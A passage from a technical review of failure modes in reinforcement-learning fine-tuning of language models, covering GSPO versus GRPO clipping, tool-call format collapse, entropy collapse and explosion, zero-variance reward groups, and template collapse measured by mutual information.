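The rule is more trustworthy as a description of a trade-off than as a forecast. Its derivation leaves out clipping and assumes that the delay is short compared with the time the reward takes to settle. That assumption fails at the threshold, where the two are equal. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed the threshold only in a toy problem where a policy chooses from a fixed set of options, because their language model runs were too stable to test it.

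### One ratio for the whole response

In a mixture-of-experts model, ratios can jump even after a small update. A router sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. A slight change in the weights can switch a token to different experts, which abruptly changes its probability. Zheng and colleagues report that in a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10 per cent of the experts active for a given response changed with each update.

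Their algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization or GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

s = (probability of the response now / probability when generated)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a response of 1,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then s = 10^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0023. GRPO would give that one token a weight of 10, whereas GSPO gives all 1,000 a weight of 1.0023. Without the length correction s would be 10, and a second such token would make it 100.

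Because s stays so close to 1, the clipping range must be tiny. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. Clipping would remove the example response from the update if its advantage were positive. If its advantage were negative, the response would stay in, as it would under GRPO, but at almost normal weight, so the one-sided gap in clipping would barely enlarge the update. Averaging can also hide changes in token probabilities. If half of the tokens double in probability and the other half fall by half, s is exactly 1.

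Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per batch. GSPO trained stably and, for the same compute, reached a higher reward than GRPO and better scores on maths and programming benchmarks. GRPO converged properly only with routing replay, which reuses earlier expert choices. Zheng and colleagues argue that the probability of a single token can jump when the experts change, but that the probability of a whole response barely moves because the model keeps its general language ability. The comparison covers only one model and was run by GSPO's developers, who also used the algorithm to train the released Qwen3 models.

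Later work supports the claim of stability more than the explanation for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same size with and without s as a weight, keeping the clip in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which is unsurprising because s is almost always within a fraction of a per cent of 1. The paper suggests that the stability comes from clipping whole responses. But both versions also gave every token in a response equal weight, so the test can't show which of the two features matters.

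On small models without experts, Liu and Chen found that GSPO's accuracy was only 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO's. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that a shared ratio blurs the contribution of individual tokens and that a very tight clip may slow learning. In their later paper, Zheng, Lin and colleagues returned to token-level clipping and found that, with routing replay, it also trained mixture-of-experts models stably. When ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts run, Verma recommends checking the largest ratio, how widely the router spreads tokens and how much work each expert gets.

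### Structural collapse in tool use

A model that uses tools must write each call in an exact format, or the software can't run it. A small shift in a few tokens can therefore reduce the reward to zero. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to small Qwen models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark that requires several tool calls over a conversation. The models earned a positive reward only if they completed the whole interaction.

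In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the reward dropped suddenly, and KL spiked and stayed high. The model's average benchmark score fell from 3.5 per cent to zero. The researchers sorted its outputs by structure at different points in training. At first the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of tool-call markup began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually the dominant output was a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

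The collapsed model could still choose and call tools. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, in two formats. In the format used for training, its score fell from 31.6 before training to 0. In ACEBench's own format, its score fell only from 26.00 to 24.75, whereas a model that had lost the underlying skill would have failed in both. However, the surviving skill was mostly for single steps. In ACEBench's format, the model scored zero on multi-turn tasks both before and after training, so these results can't show that reinforcement learning left multi-step ability intact.

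For this model, supervised training on worked examples of tool use before reinforcement learning made the reward and KL curves smooth. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point to the benchmark score, raising it from 16.75 to 17.25. Supervised training also made the model dependent on the training format. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 24.1 on ACEBench in that format and zero in ACEBench's own format.

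Qwen3-1.7B was harder to stabilise. Supervised training before reinforcement learning took it to a much higher reward than reinforcement learning alone, but it still collapsed and finished with a score of zero. Hao and colleagues blame the model's "thinking" mode, which they had suppressed by inserting an empty reasoning block before each action and removing the block for the update. If the trainer then scored the actions without that block in the context, its probabilities differed from the generator's, and part of the collapse may be a pipeline failure.

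Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to failed questions worked better for both models, which reached final scores of 20.0 and 23.25. Lowering the learning rate did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the same way, as a rate of 0.000001 gave smaller gains than 0.00001.

These experiments show that the damage is in the control tokens, but not what made those tokens more probable. Hao and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of guidance on structure during exploration. A run that excluded the control tokens from the update would test whether their gradients cause the collapse or are only a symptom of it.

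### Instability in rarely seen tool states

In the Qwen runs, the KL spikes revealed the problem. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a slower failure in which loss, reward, entropy and average KL all look normal while a small part of the training data becomes unstable.

Tool output, such as a search result or an error message, gives the model text it would not have written itself, and the reference policy often gives low probability to the actions that follow. Even a modest change to the policy can then produce a large ratio. As training goes on, the agent uses tools more, and these states make up more of the data. Microsoft notes that the variance of the gradient grows with the average squared ratio. If 5 per cent of tokens come after tool output and their average squared ratio rises from 1 to 5 while that of the other tokens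 stays at 1, the average over the whole batch rises only to 1.2, which an engineer might easily mistake for noise.

Microsoft therefore measured the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio separately for states after tool calls and states in ordinary text. In a small experiment, it grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in ordinary text. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed this growth, which is good evidence that tool output was involved.

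The link to reward crashes is weaker. Microsoft describes its experiment as short and small, and the claim that growing tails lead to late failures rests mainly on the company's experience with larger systems. Microsoft's formula for the ratio divides by the probability under a reference policy. If that policy is the frozen starting model, a growing ratio may partly reflect the agent learning to use its tools. The weights in PPO and GRPO instead depend on the policy that generated the response, which is usually much closer to the current one.

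Both accounts suggest separating the logs by type of text. The Qwen collapse began with a few markers, and the instability Microsoft reported began after tool calls. An average over all tokens gives little weight to the markers or to the text that follows tool calls.

### Signs of a damaged policy

In a clear policy failure, several measurements change at around the same time. The gradient norm jumps, the largest ratios grow, and KL rises along with the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens that the clip drops. More responses are malformed, repetitive or empty. The reward and the held-out score fall, whereas in a proxy failure the reward can keep rising.

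Whether these signs are visible depends on how the software summarises them. Take a batch of 1,000 tokens in which 999 have a ratio of 1 and one has risen in probability from 0.001 to 0.04:

| Summary of the batch | Ordinary value | With the extreme token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1 | 1.039 |
| 95th percentile of the ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Mean KL estimate | 0 | 0.003 |
| Largest ratio | 1 | 40 |
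| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 415 |

The KL estimate uses the formula from *DeepSeekMath* and assumes that the reference also gave the token a probability of 0.001. The effective sample size is the square of the summed ratios divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many equally weighted tokens would carry as much information, and one token has cut it by more than half. The mean ratio and mean KL barely change, and even the 95th percentile that Microsoft uses doesn't change until at least one token in twenty is affected. Microsoft also tracks effective sample size, but warns that it depends on window size and batch structure.

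Clip fraction is easy to misread. Software that counts only the tokens the clip drops leaves out those with high ratios and negative advantages, because the clip never drops them. The meaning of the fraction also depends on the algorithm. GSPO drops about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it was more efficient in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

A jump in the gradient norm may be a result of the damage. Gradients can become large because the policy has already begun to produce nonsense or because a verifier suddenly gives wrong rewards. A jump also doesn't guarantee a fall in reward, as the AppWorld run without a KL penalty showed. An engineer needs measurements from every step to tell whether the ratios, the malformed outputs or the rewards changed first.

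Training with one update per batch, on rollouts from the current weights, helps narrow down the cause of a crash. Every ratio should then be 1, so neither stale rollouts nor the gap in the clip can explain it, though too high a learning rate could. If the ratio between the trainer's probabilities and the generator's still has a long tail, the two programs are assigning different probabilities to the same text.

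## When responses stop varying

Training can also stall when nothing is wrong with the policy. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so some responses must earn more than others. To detect a loss of variety, engineers track the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities and the share of zero-variance groups, in which every response to a prompt earns the same reward. A fall in entropy and a rise in zero-variance groups can each happen alone and need different remedies, though papers often treat them as one event.

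### Uniform rewards from varied text

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the grader gives 1 or 0. The G responses in a group are independent draws from the same policy, so the chance that all of them are right is p^G and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate on the prompt | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
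|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

Entropy does not appear in the formula. A model that tries eight quite different approaches to a hard problem and fails every time produces a zero-variance group at high entropy. *TRCA* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, points out that the failed attempts in such a group may behave differently along the way but can't be ranked by their final outcomes.

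Low entropy also does not guarantee uniform rewards. An average entropy of 0.01 per token looks like a collapse on most charts. But over a response of 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10, which is the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 responses. Some of those may be right and others wrong.

Models with the same average success rate can have very different shares of zero-variance groups. A model that solves half its prompts 98 per cent of the time and the other half 2 per cent of the time averages 50 per cent, and with 8 responses per prompt, 85 per cent of its groups have zero variance. A model that solves every prompt half the time has the same average, but only 0.8 per cent of its groups have zero variance. Engineers therefore need to log the share directly. *LEEPS* (2026) uses the complement, the fraction of groups with both right and wrong responses, and calls it the non-trivial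 ratio. Separate counts of all-right and all-wrong groups are more useful still, because all-right groups call for harder prompts, while all-wrong groups call for easier prompts or more attempts.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups have zero reward variance. For groups of 8 responses, this rate is about 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or 8.3 per cent. According to the paper, 85 per cent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training, and the policy was effectively frozen.

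*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and finds a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. A weaker model will fail completely on more problems whatever made it weak, so the correlation can't show that the lack of training signal from those problems hurt its performance.

Sampling a larger group of responses makes it less likely that they all receive the same reward. On a prompt with a 2 per cent success rate, going from 8 responses to 64 cuts that chance from 85 to 27 per cent. But in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that larger groups and batches had only minor effects on how entropy changed during training.

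### Refilling the batch

*DAPO* offers one remedy for each problem. Dynamic sampling deals with uniform rewards by replacing zero-variance groups with fresh ones. However, *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the software discards a group only after generating all its responses. With 8 responses per group and a 2 per cent success rate, it has to generate 6.7 groups on average for each one it keeps.

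verl's *Recipe* (2025) for DAPO, part of the documentation for an open-source training library, shows what happens when usable groups run out. The example configuration generates 1,536 groups at a time to fill a batch of 512. If ten rounds of generation are not enough, which means that fewer than one group in 30 was usable, the program stops with an error message that tells the engineer to check the data. In that setup, a severe shortage of signal would end the run before it could show up as a falling reward.

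The same page lists one training run with dynamic sampling, which reached 52 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, and one without it, which reached 50 per cent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. Dynamic sampling may still save training steps, but these runs are weak evidence that it raises the final score.

He and colleagues filter out zero-variance groups for another reason, which is that these groups still count towards any KL penalty or entropy bonus. That term then carries more relative weight and can make training less stable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect with 190 maths problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always succeeded or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update.

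Some methods try to extract a signal from zero-variance groups instead. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, which computes advantages from each token's entropy when the rewards are all the same. The policy therefore keeps updating, even though the rewards provide no evidence about which response was better.

The filter also keeps nearly uniform groups, where a lone correct response gets a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that this happens even when the response reached the right answer by luck.

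### How success lowers entropy

Suppose the policy must choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If an update rewards the likely token and raises it to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the update rewards the unlikely token and raises it to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. Penalizing the likely token raises entropy, and penalizing the unlikely one lowers it.

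Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive a general rule. For small updates, and if the score of each token can move independently, a token's contribution to the change in entropy has the same sign as

−A × (log π + H)

where A is the token's advantage, π its probability and H the entropy at that position. The sign changes at π = e^(−H), which is 0.72 in the example. Rewarding a token above this threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy.

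The policy samples likely tokens far more often than unlikely ones, but the updates would still cancel on average if both led to success equally often. Entropy falls because the tokens a model prefers usually work better than the alternatives. Cui, Zhang and colleagues express this as a covariance between a token's probability and the update to its score in verl's *Recipe* (2025) for countering entropy collapse, and report that the covariance stays positive during training.

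The covariance explains the direction of the change better than its size. When Hao, Wang and colleagues compared it with the measured change in entropy in three models, the correlation was never above 0.05. Their own estimate had correlations of 0.39 to 0.42. They also found that entropy collapsed quickly in a model trained only on successes and stayed high in one trained only on failures.

Entropy can fall very fast. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, and entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. The curve looked much the same with one update per batch as with eight, so the collapse can't require stale rollouts or clipping.

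He and colleagues, however, found that making one update per batch slowed the collapse considerably. Step size may explain part of the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues report a learning rate 2.83 times as high for their runs with one update per batch.

### The dispute over entropy and performance

If entropy always fell as accuracy rose, an engineer could use it to predict when a run would stop improving. Cui and colleagues make this case in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained 11 open models from four families without a KL penalty and fitted the curve

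R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the validation score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants. When entropy reaches zero, the score is b − a, and the curve allows no further gain. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The two figures fit the formula well: for a model that starts with an entropy of 0.25, it predicts that a 73 per cent loss of entropy yields 75 per cent of the gain.

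However, a good fit doesn't mean the model has to lose entropy to improve. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither affected the other. One way to test this is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still rises.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and hovered around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of a run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

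Across their runs, the relationship between entropy and average accuracy depended on the test. The rank correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On five sets of maths problems it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. Entropy correlated more consistently with the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, at 0.13 to 0.59 on the same five sets. This suggests that entropy is a better indicator of the range of problems the model can solve than of its accuracy on a typical attempt.

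Cui and colleagues' own remedies are further evidence against treating the curve as a law. One of them, KL-Cov, restrains the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov averaged 52.2 across seven maths benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.8 for GRPO, and 40.6 compared with 38.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The formula therefore describes GRPO without any protection for entropy, and both groups have trained models that scored higher than it would allow.

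Low entropy may still be a warning. In experiments by He and colleagues, a faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test scores. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its correct and its incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Deliberately lowering entropy in one run made both effects worse.

But some training methods aim for low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that using negative entropy as the entire reward, with no correct answers, improves reasoning. In the AppWorld experiments, two variants ended with almost the same entropy, but their held-out scores were about 10 points apart. Low entropy isn't enough to diagnose a failure, but it is a reason to check how many problems the model can still solve in repeated attempts.

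### A higher clip and too much entropy

The second remedy in *DAPO*, clip-higher, addresses the loss of entropy. The ordinary clip stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent within a batch. This limit never affects a token that starts at 0.9, since no probability can reach 1.08, but a token that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28 per cent and leaves the lower one unchanged. The difference is tiny in one batch but compounds over many. A token that hit the limit in ten successive batches would rise from 0.01 to 0.062 under the old limit and to 0.118 under the new one.

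Jin and colleagues tested the two limits separately. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Letting a token's probability fall by up to 28 per cent instead of 20 caused the worst collapse of any setting they tried, because the trainer could make unlikely tokens even less likely. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the tokens dropped for exceeding the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those dropped for falling below the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

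The effect on accuracy is less certain. In Cui and colleagues' comparison of clip-higher with their own methods, clip-higher raised the average score from 45.8 to 47.2 for the larger model and from 38.6 to 38.8 for the smaller one. Clip-higher has no effect when each batch is used for only one update.

A higher clip can also raise entropy too much. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and saw entropy surge between steps 10 and 80. Accuracy climbed during the surge, but after about step 100 it levelled off while entropy stayed high and erratic. They call this entropy explosion, which is distinct from the exploding gradients that can occur when updates damage a policy.

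Wu and colleagues traced most of the surge to responses with negative advantages. This agrees with the two-token example, in which penalising a likely token spreads probability over its alternatives. When a model fails most of its attempts at a problem, GRPO penalises every failure, and those failures contain many of the tokens the model is likely to produce.

Wu and colleagues replace the group's mean reward with a quantile. In one setting, the baseline is 0 if the model solves the prompt up to 60 per cent of the time and 1 if it solves the prompt more often. With two correct responses out of eight, the six failures get an advantage of zero and only the successes affect the update, while with seven correct, only the failure affects it. They report steadier entropy and continued gains in accuracy. A zero-variance group still produces no signal, since all its rewards equal the baseline.

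They also argue that tuning the clip has only marginal effects and can't solve the problem. But in their own results, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3 per cent with an upper limit of 20 per cent and 40.6 per cent with a limit of 26 per cent. An 8-point difference on 30 problems could be partly due to chance, but it is too large to dismiss. The later plateau still occurred at every setting.

### Narrowing as the optimum

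Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a loss of variety follows from the objective, even without a fault in the training. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of each response's probability times its reward. If one response has the highest reward, moving probability to it from any other response raises the sum, so the best possible policy gives that response every time.

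Better exploration wouldn't change this, because the optimum is the same even if the trainer samples every possible response equally. A perfect reward wouldn't change it either. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective has the same value however the policy divides its probability among them, so it doesn't preserve variety.

A KL penalty does change the optimum. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

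(probability under the reference) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the reference produces the first three times as often as the second. Both have a reward of 1, so the exponential multiplies them equally and the ratio stays at three to one for any value of β. But a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly. If a length penalty takes 0.1 off the first solution's reward and β is 0.04, the weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, the second becomes more likely relative to the first by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The optimal policy would then produce the second solution about four times as often as the first.

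Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that training favours the likelier of two outcomes even when they are equally good. They analyse a policy that picks one outcome from a fixed list, with no sampling noise. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

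where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. Take two good outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a bad one with 0.2, and let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the likelier outcome pulls ahead.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, but their argument for exponential growth assumes that the advantage stays roughly constant. In the example, the advantage of the good outcomes equals the probability of the bad one, so the advantage shrinks as training succeeds. The drift slows as the advantage shrinks, and would stop if only equally good outcomes remained.

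They also tested the idea on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO concentrated on one region, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the policy covered all four. They measured each policy's distance from one that picks outcomes in proportion to reward, which is what their method is designed to produce. On a maths problem where a flawed answer earns partial credit, such a policy would be a poor choice because it would keep giving that answer.

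Whether narrowing counts as a failure therefore depends on the task. A model that always answers a maths question correctly in the same way has lost nothing that the reward measured. But a model used to propose candidate molecules becomes much less useful if it keeps proposing the same ones, even though its training reward may be the same.

### From a plateau to a fall

A loss of variety in responses rarely lowers the reward by itself. When the policy concentrates on responses that already succeed, the average reward rises. When the responses within each group all get the same reward, the reward provides no gradient, so the policy stays the same and the reward curve flattens. For the reward to fall, something else must change the policy, the prompts or the grading.

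If most groups have zero variance, other terms in the objective can drive the policy's updates. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference and can undo some of what it has learned. An entropy bonus pulls it towards more random text. Xu and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus can dominate the advantages and degrade performance, and He and colleagues found its effect very sensitive to its weight and to the training data.

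Noise can also cause harm when rewards have more than two values. In the *RLNVR* example, the spread of rewards within a group shrank as the responses became more alike. Because GRPO divides by that spread, a given difference in reward has 5.5 times as much influence on the advantage in the later group. If the remaining differences come mostly from an inconsistent grader, the policy gets full-sized updates in roughly random directions. This could lead to a policy failure even though the advantages in the logs would look normal.

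A simpler explanation is that the prompts changed. A policy that has settled on one approach may do well until a curriculum introduces problems on which that approach fails. Its reward then drops, and because its responses vary little, it may be slow to find another.

A destructive update came first in BS-5, the fifth training round of a stress test in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In the test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the criteria for grading its own responses and was trained on them. The trained model then wrote the criteria for the next round. By the fourth round, the model's average score on agent tasks had fallen from 51.1 to 22.7 while its training reward kept rising. BS-5 started from the fourth-round model.

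At step 20 of BS-5, one very large update disrupted the policy, and KL peaked at 0.74, nearly nine times the previous round's maximum. The gradient norm then fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the model learned nothing useful in the remaining 50 steps. Mei and colleagues explain that the four responses in each group had become nearly identical, which left no differences in reward. Training reward averaged 0.19 for the round, down from 0.66 in the round before.

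KL later fell to 0.055 because, with the advantages at zero, only the KL penalty was still moving the policy, and it pulled the policy towards a reference model. Mei and colleagues say that KL in these rounds measured drift from the preceding model, which had already lost most of its ability on agent tasks. The fall in KL was therefore not evidence of recovery, since the policy could move closer to that model without getting any better at the task. BS-5 never produced a checkpoint fit to evaluate.

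The entropy readings don't fit the description of near-identical outputs. Entropy ended at 1.27, higher than at the end of the successful first and second rounds, and a policy with that much entropy would normally produce varied texts. The responses may have been alike only in their scores, for example because most were incoherent and earned no reward. Mei and colleagues suggest treating a minimum entropy below 0.70 as a warning sign. BS-5 did dip to 0.69, but so did the second round, which gave the best results on agent tasks, and the first round fell to 0.23 without collapsing.

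## Loss of exploration that entropy does not show

Entropy can stay at a healthy level while a model's reasoning stops depending on the question. Training software measures entropy as how unsure the model is of its next token given one prompt, which doesn't show whether a different prompt would have led to different reasoning. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this failure template collapse. They found it in agents (models that act over several turns) that they trained on puzzles, maths, web shopping and similar tasks.

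### A two-prompt example

Suppose two models each receive two prompts equally often: "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and "In how many orders can five people queue?" Each model begins its reasoning with one of four plans. The table gives the probability of each plan for each model.

| Model and prompt | "Break it down" | "Try small cases" | "Work backwards" | "List what is given" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
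| Templated, divisors | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Templated, queue | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Responsive, divisors | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Responsive, queue | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The templated model has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 on each prompt, and the responsive model has only ln 2 = 0.69. An engineer who watched only entropy would think the templated model explores more, although it ignores the question.

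Mutual information separates the two. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning pooled over all prompts, H(Z | X) is the average entropy within a prompt, and I(X; Z) is the mutual information. Both models use the four plans equally often overall, so H(Z) is 1.39 for each. The mutual information is therefore 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 for the templated model and 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69 for the responsive one.

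Low entropy with high mutual information can be perfectly healthy, since it describes a model with one suitable approach to each question.

### Scoring reasoning against other prompts

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. For each piece of reasoning, they compute the probability that the model would write it given the prompt that produced it, and given every other prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the question, the original prompt should usually give the highest probability. Retrieval accuracy is the share of responses for which it does. Under complete template collapse, this share falls to chance, which is 12.5 per cent for a batch of eight prompts.

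A second version of the proxy averages the following quantity over responses, where n is the number of tokens in the reasoning:

(1/n) × [log p(Z | own prompt) − log(average of p(Z | prompt) over the batch)]

If we treat each plan in the example as a single token, the result for the templated model is ln 0.25 − ln 0.25 = 0. For the responsive model, it is ln 0.50 − ln 0.25 = 0.69, which matches the exact value. Wang and colleagues also divide this difference by a running standard deviation to make the readings steadier during training.

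The bracket can't exceed the log of the number of prompts, which is 2.08 for eight prompts, and a few words specific to the prompt may be enough to reach that ceiling. A model that copied out the question and then wrote boilerplate could therefore score well, so reading some of the responses is still worthwhile.

The proxy compares each response's scores under every prompt in the batch, but a trainer normally scores a response only under its own prompt. With 8 prompts and 16 responses each, the comparison takes 1,024 scores, 896 of them new, although Wang and colleagues say the proxy needs no additional model or inference pass. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. But the number of scores grows with the square of the number of prompts. A batch the size of *DAPO*'s would need about 4.2 million, so a large run would have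 to score a small sample instead.

### Low reward variance and the drift towards templates

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. Like He and colleagues, they start from the fact that a KL penalty or entropy bonus gains weight when rewards hardly differ. They show that the reward-driven part of the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward-driven gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. They argue that these terms dominate on low-variance prompts and gradually erase the differences between prompts.

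The bound assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. It doesn't hold for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation and can therefore amplify noise, as in the *RLNVR* example.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of reward variance by training Qwen2.5-3B four times on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. At each step, each run used only one quarter of the prompts, selected by ranking them by reward variance.

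| Prompts used | Success rate (%) | Mutual-information proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is good evidence that training on high-variance prompts improves both success and dependence on the input, but weaker evidence that the KL and entropy terms reduce that dependence. A KL penalty pulls the response to each prompt towards what the reference model would write for the same prompt, and the reference model's reasoning can itself depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the two terms, entropy changed but mutual information hardly moved. If the terms were reducing dependence on the input, weakening them should have restored some of it. Sampling noise, the other cause Wang and colleagues propose, fits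 these results better.

Their remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering, ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those with the highest variance until they account for 90 per cent of the batch's total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the filter keeps the first three. *DAPO*'s filter would keep six, because it removes only prompts with zero variance.

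The filter raised the average peak success rate in all 11 combinations of algorithm, model and input type tested, and raised the peak rate in 30 of the 40 individual comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, the gains ranged from 8 to 20 points across four separate comparisons, so the improvement is more certain than its size. On Sokoban, the filter also cut the time per step by 26 to 41 per cent, because fewer responses reached the gradient calculation.

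With GRPO, the filter lowered success by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. In the second comparison, all the prompts had similar variances, so the filter had little basis for choosing between them. High variance can also come from luck. When Wang and colleagues made at least 80 per cent of FrozenLake's moves random, the filter's advantage disappeared.

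### How well the proxy tracks performance

Across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filter strengths, the best version of the mutual-information proxy had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The 0.39 correlation is moderate, and some of it may come from the filter, which raised both mutual information and success.

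Individual runs can depart far from the trend, partly because reasoning that depends on the question can still be wrong. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the unfiltered run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.54 and a peak success rate of 17 per cent. One variant of the variance filter had a lower retrieval accuracy, 0.36, but the highest success rate, 45 per cent. Selecting prompts by response length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, but the lowest success rate, 16 per cent, and that run collapsed.

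The proxy may be more useful as an early warning within one run. Wang and colleagues report that the proxy fell well before task success did. Entropy stayed high, but it also spiked in the unfiltered run, so an engineer watching for sudden rises as well as falls would have had a warning from entropy too.

Reasoning length is an easier sign to measure. It fell in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues checked it, but a model that has learned to solve a task efficiently will also write less. The share of correctly formatted responses does not help detect the loss, because it stayed near perfect in runs with low mutual information.

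### The Echo Trap

The idea grew out of an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on three small tasks, including Bandit, in which the agent chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Early in training, the model reasoned about the options in different ways, but its later responses repeated the same phrases and reached the same decision. The researchers named this the Echo Trap. Training rewards reasoning that works locally, so the model produces more of it, and the next batch reinforces it again.

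The paper also records when each measurement changed. The reward columns below are for PPO, but the paper does not specify which algorithm produced the gradient spikes.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
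| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

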